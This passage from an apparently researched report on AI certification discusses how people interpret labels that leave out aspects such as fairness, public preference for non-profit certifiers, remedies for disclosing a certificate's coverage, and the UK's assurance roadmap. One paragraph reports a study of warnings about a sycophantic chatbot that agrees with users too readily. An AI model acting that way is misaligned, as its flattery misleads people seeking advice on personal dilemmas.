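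People may also fill in missing information. Pfeuffer (2025), in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, showed 102 participants an imaginary smart fridge and voice assistant, first without a label and then with labels that rated data security and privacy as low, intermediate or high. Trust rose with the rating. Without a label, trust was about the same as with an intermediate rating, and Pfeuffer concludes that participants assumed an intermediate level without justification. The middling scores could also mean that participants didn't know how much to trust the products. But if people do assume an intermediate level, a company with poor privacy would be trusted more without a label than with an accurate one.

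*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a study of automated investment advice, cites a 2024 study that found that AI certification labels had no effect. It also describes a possible "trust tipping point", above which a label adds nothing because people already consider the system trustworthy enough.

Pfeuffer's experiment comes closest to testing how people interpret uneven coverage, but its participants without a label had no information, so it didn't test a certificate that leaves out one aspect. A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could randomly assign participants to see a hiring system with no certificate, with a security certificate, or with the same certificate plus a statement that nobody had assessed fairness, and then ask them how fair the system was. If people rated the system as fairer with the security certificate alone than with no certificate, they would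 be reading too much into it, and the third group's ratings would show whether the statement helped.

### Whose certificate people trust

People prefer certifiers that do not make a profit. In an online experiment on four kinds of AI decision, Blösser and Weihrauch (2024), in *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, found that consumers approved most of governments, then of non-profit certifiers, and least of for-profit ones. In the Swiss survey, 49 percent of participants said the government should award the label, 37 percent said a non-governmental organisation and only 5 percent said a company. In *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), an interview study, many interviewees liked the idea of a central body, though one wanted users to certify AI.

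CertX, TÜV Austria and AIUC are all companies. People might prefer a government certifier, but that would not widen its coverage, and people who trust the certifier more may be less inclined to check what it assessed.

### Ways to disclose coverage

The table compares five remedies, using a hiring system with a certificate for security, transparency and reliability but not fairness.

| Remedy | What would change | Main cost |
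|---|---|---|
| Scope statement | The certificate also states "Fairness not assessed" | Cheap to print, but easy to overlook |
| Separate grades | Each aspect gets a grade, and fairness gets "not assessed" | The scheme needs defensible thresholds for every grade |
| Required minimum set | No certificate until someone has assessed fairness | More expensive assessments and fewer applicants |
| Several certificates | The developer gets a fairness certificate from another body | Extra fees, and buyers must check that both certificates apply to the same version |
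| Public report | Anyone can read the tests and their results | The developer exposes its weaknesses |

HITRUST already names the risks that its security certification excludes. Such a statement is honest and easy to make, but related evidence suggests that it may not change what people do. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a sycophantic chatbot, one that agrees with users too readily. Participants saw no label, a notice that they were talking to an AI, a warning about sycophancy, or a warning that also described the impact of sycophancy.

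The plain notice made no measurable difference. The two warnings slightly lowered trust in the chatbot's morals (by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations) and in its performance (by 0.11), and they did little to reduce the influence of its advice. A warning about a known flaw is different from a statement that nobody has looked for one. Still, a specific statement such as "not tested for discrimination" will probably work better than a general reference to the scheme's scope, though neither is likely to have much effect.

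Separate grades for each aspect have better support, since participants in Pfeuffer's study adjusted their trust to the rating. But that result was for a single rating, and people may read eight less carefully. An aspect without a grade needs a visible "not assessed" label, or readers may assume it is average.

Several certificates together can cover what each one leaves out, but people then have more labels to understand. One interviewee in Scharowski and colleagues' study compared the problem to organic food, where shoppers can hardly tell the 20 or so labels apart.

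Public reports are most useful to professional buyers, journalists and researchers, because few consumers could interpret them. Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that a company which documents its system's limitations reveals its weaknesses to regulators, opponents in court and competitors, a disadvantage that a rival avoids by publishing little. Scheme owners could reduce this disadvantage by requiring a report from every applicant.

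A required minimum set is the only remedy in the table that does not depend on anyone reading anything. This matters because the people an AI system affects, such as rejected job applicants, often never see its certificate and so cannot compare grades. But Cihon and colleagues caution that burdensome assessments can deter certification applicants who would have passed, and that uniform requirements can ignore local circumstances. The minimum set should therefore depend on how the system is used. For aspects without good tests, such as human oversight, a minimum might only produce more documents.

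### Should buyers be able to rank systems?

Papakonstantinou and colleagues want certificates to let buyers rank AI systems by trustworthiness. They argue that because buyers cannot distinguish a careful company from one that only markets itself as careful, buyers discount both companies' claims and the careful one gets no return on its investment. In a survey they cite, 73 percent of 56 venture-capital practitioners agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 27 percent felt they had the in-house expertise to judge those practices.

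Their model is LEED, a rating system for green buildings. Buildings earn partial credit in categories such as energy, water and materials, and can reach one of four levels without a perfect score in any category. An AI system could similarly start at a basic tier and move up as its maker gathered evidence of its benefits in real use.

One objection is that companies lack the means to measure all this. Papakonstantinou and colleagues reply that leading developers already have test results, monitoring logs and incident records, which certifiers would only need to standardise and verify. This reply is convincing for large developers, but less so for a small company that builds on someone else's model. Starting from existing evidence would also favour the aspects that are already easy to test, so the basic tier could be as uneven as today's schemes.

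Another objection is that law is more legitimate than a voluntary scheme. Supporters of certification accept that law has more democratic authority and enforcement power, but argue that it moves too slowly to shape a fast-changing market, and that certification can inform buyers in the meantime. They cite a Connecticut law, signed in June 2026, that creates a pilot programme for independent organisations to verify AI systems. Those organisations will check systems against objectives that the state defines, so the example supports certification under public control better than it supports purely voluntary schemes.

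Buyers may also not care about certification, and may choose by price or convenience instead. Papakonstantinou and colleagues consider this perhaps the most practical objection. They propose building certificates into purchasing rules, insurance prices and investors' checks. SOC 2 reports spread in much the same way, because corporate customers began to demand them.

A ranking would make uneven coverage harder to see, because a single tier, like an average score, can hide a weak aspect. Buyers would need the grades for each aspect alongside the tier. A label can also be recognisable without being well understood. Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten governance instruments and rated only the Digital Trust Label strong as a market signal, but its fairness category matched the expectations of just two of the 12 people Scharowski and colleagues interviewed.

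### The UK's plan for better assurance

The British government has concentrated on the quality of the assessors. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, counts more than 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market but finds the quality of their services unclear. It considers three ways to improve it:

- Professionalisation: certify or register individuals who have the necessary skills.
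- Process certification: give a quality mark to particular methods of assurance, such as a bias audit.
- Accreditation: have the national accreditation body, UKAS, confirm that assurance firms are competent.

DSIT chose to begin with professionalisation. It considered the market too immature to certify methods or accredit firms, partly because certifying a method could suggest a consensus on best practice that does not yet exist, and partly because accredited firms would have few standards to apply. The roadmap also promised a skills framework, work on the information that assessors need from developers, and an £11 million innovation fund.

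The roadmap does not address certification of AI products, so it would not settle which aspects of trustworthiness a certificate has to cover. A fully qualified auditor could still work under a scheme that leaves out fairness. The roadmap's work on access to information could help indirectly, because an assessor who gets only documents cannot run tests.

Progress since then has been mixed. The government put £10.5 million into a centre at the National Physical Laboratory in January 2026, as a central part of the innovation fund, according to *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement* (Horton, 2026). Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) reported that the promised consortium had launched in June, in partnership with BCS, the professional body for computing. The consortium is working on a voluntary code of ethics, the skills framework and a map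 of the information developers should share, according to *One year on* (2026), the programme for a September event held by the technology trade association techUK.

The profession still had no agreed competency framework or professional body at that point. DSIT had planned to open the fund for applications in spring 2026, but techUK, in its programme, still described it as opening. UKAS is developing accreditation for bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001.

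The government's website now marks the roadmap as a publication of the 2024 to 2026 Starmer government, but the work has continued. On 30 November, *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (Buckley, 2026) described delivery as "well underway". Buckley works for techUK, which leads the consortium's industry advisory group. The paper calls for reusable assurance evidence and for recognising procurement staff as decision-makers on AI governance, since most operators of essential services buy AI rather than build it. These buyers could insist on seeing a certificate's full list of requirements, which the consumers in the experiments never had.
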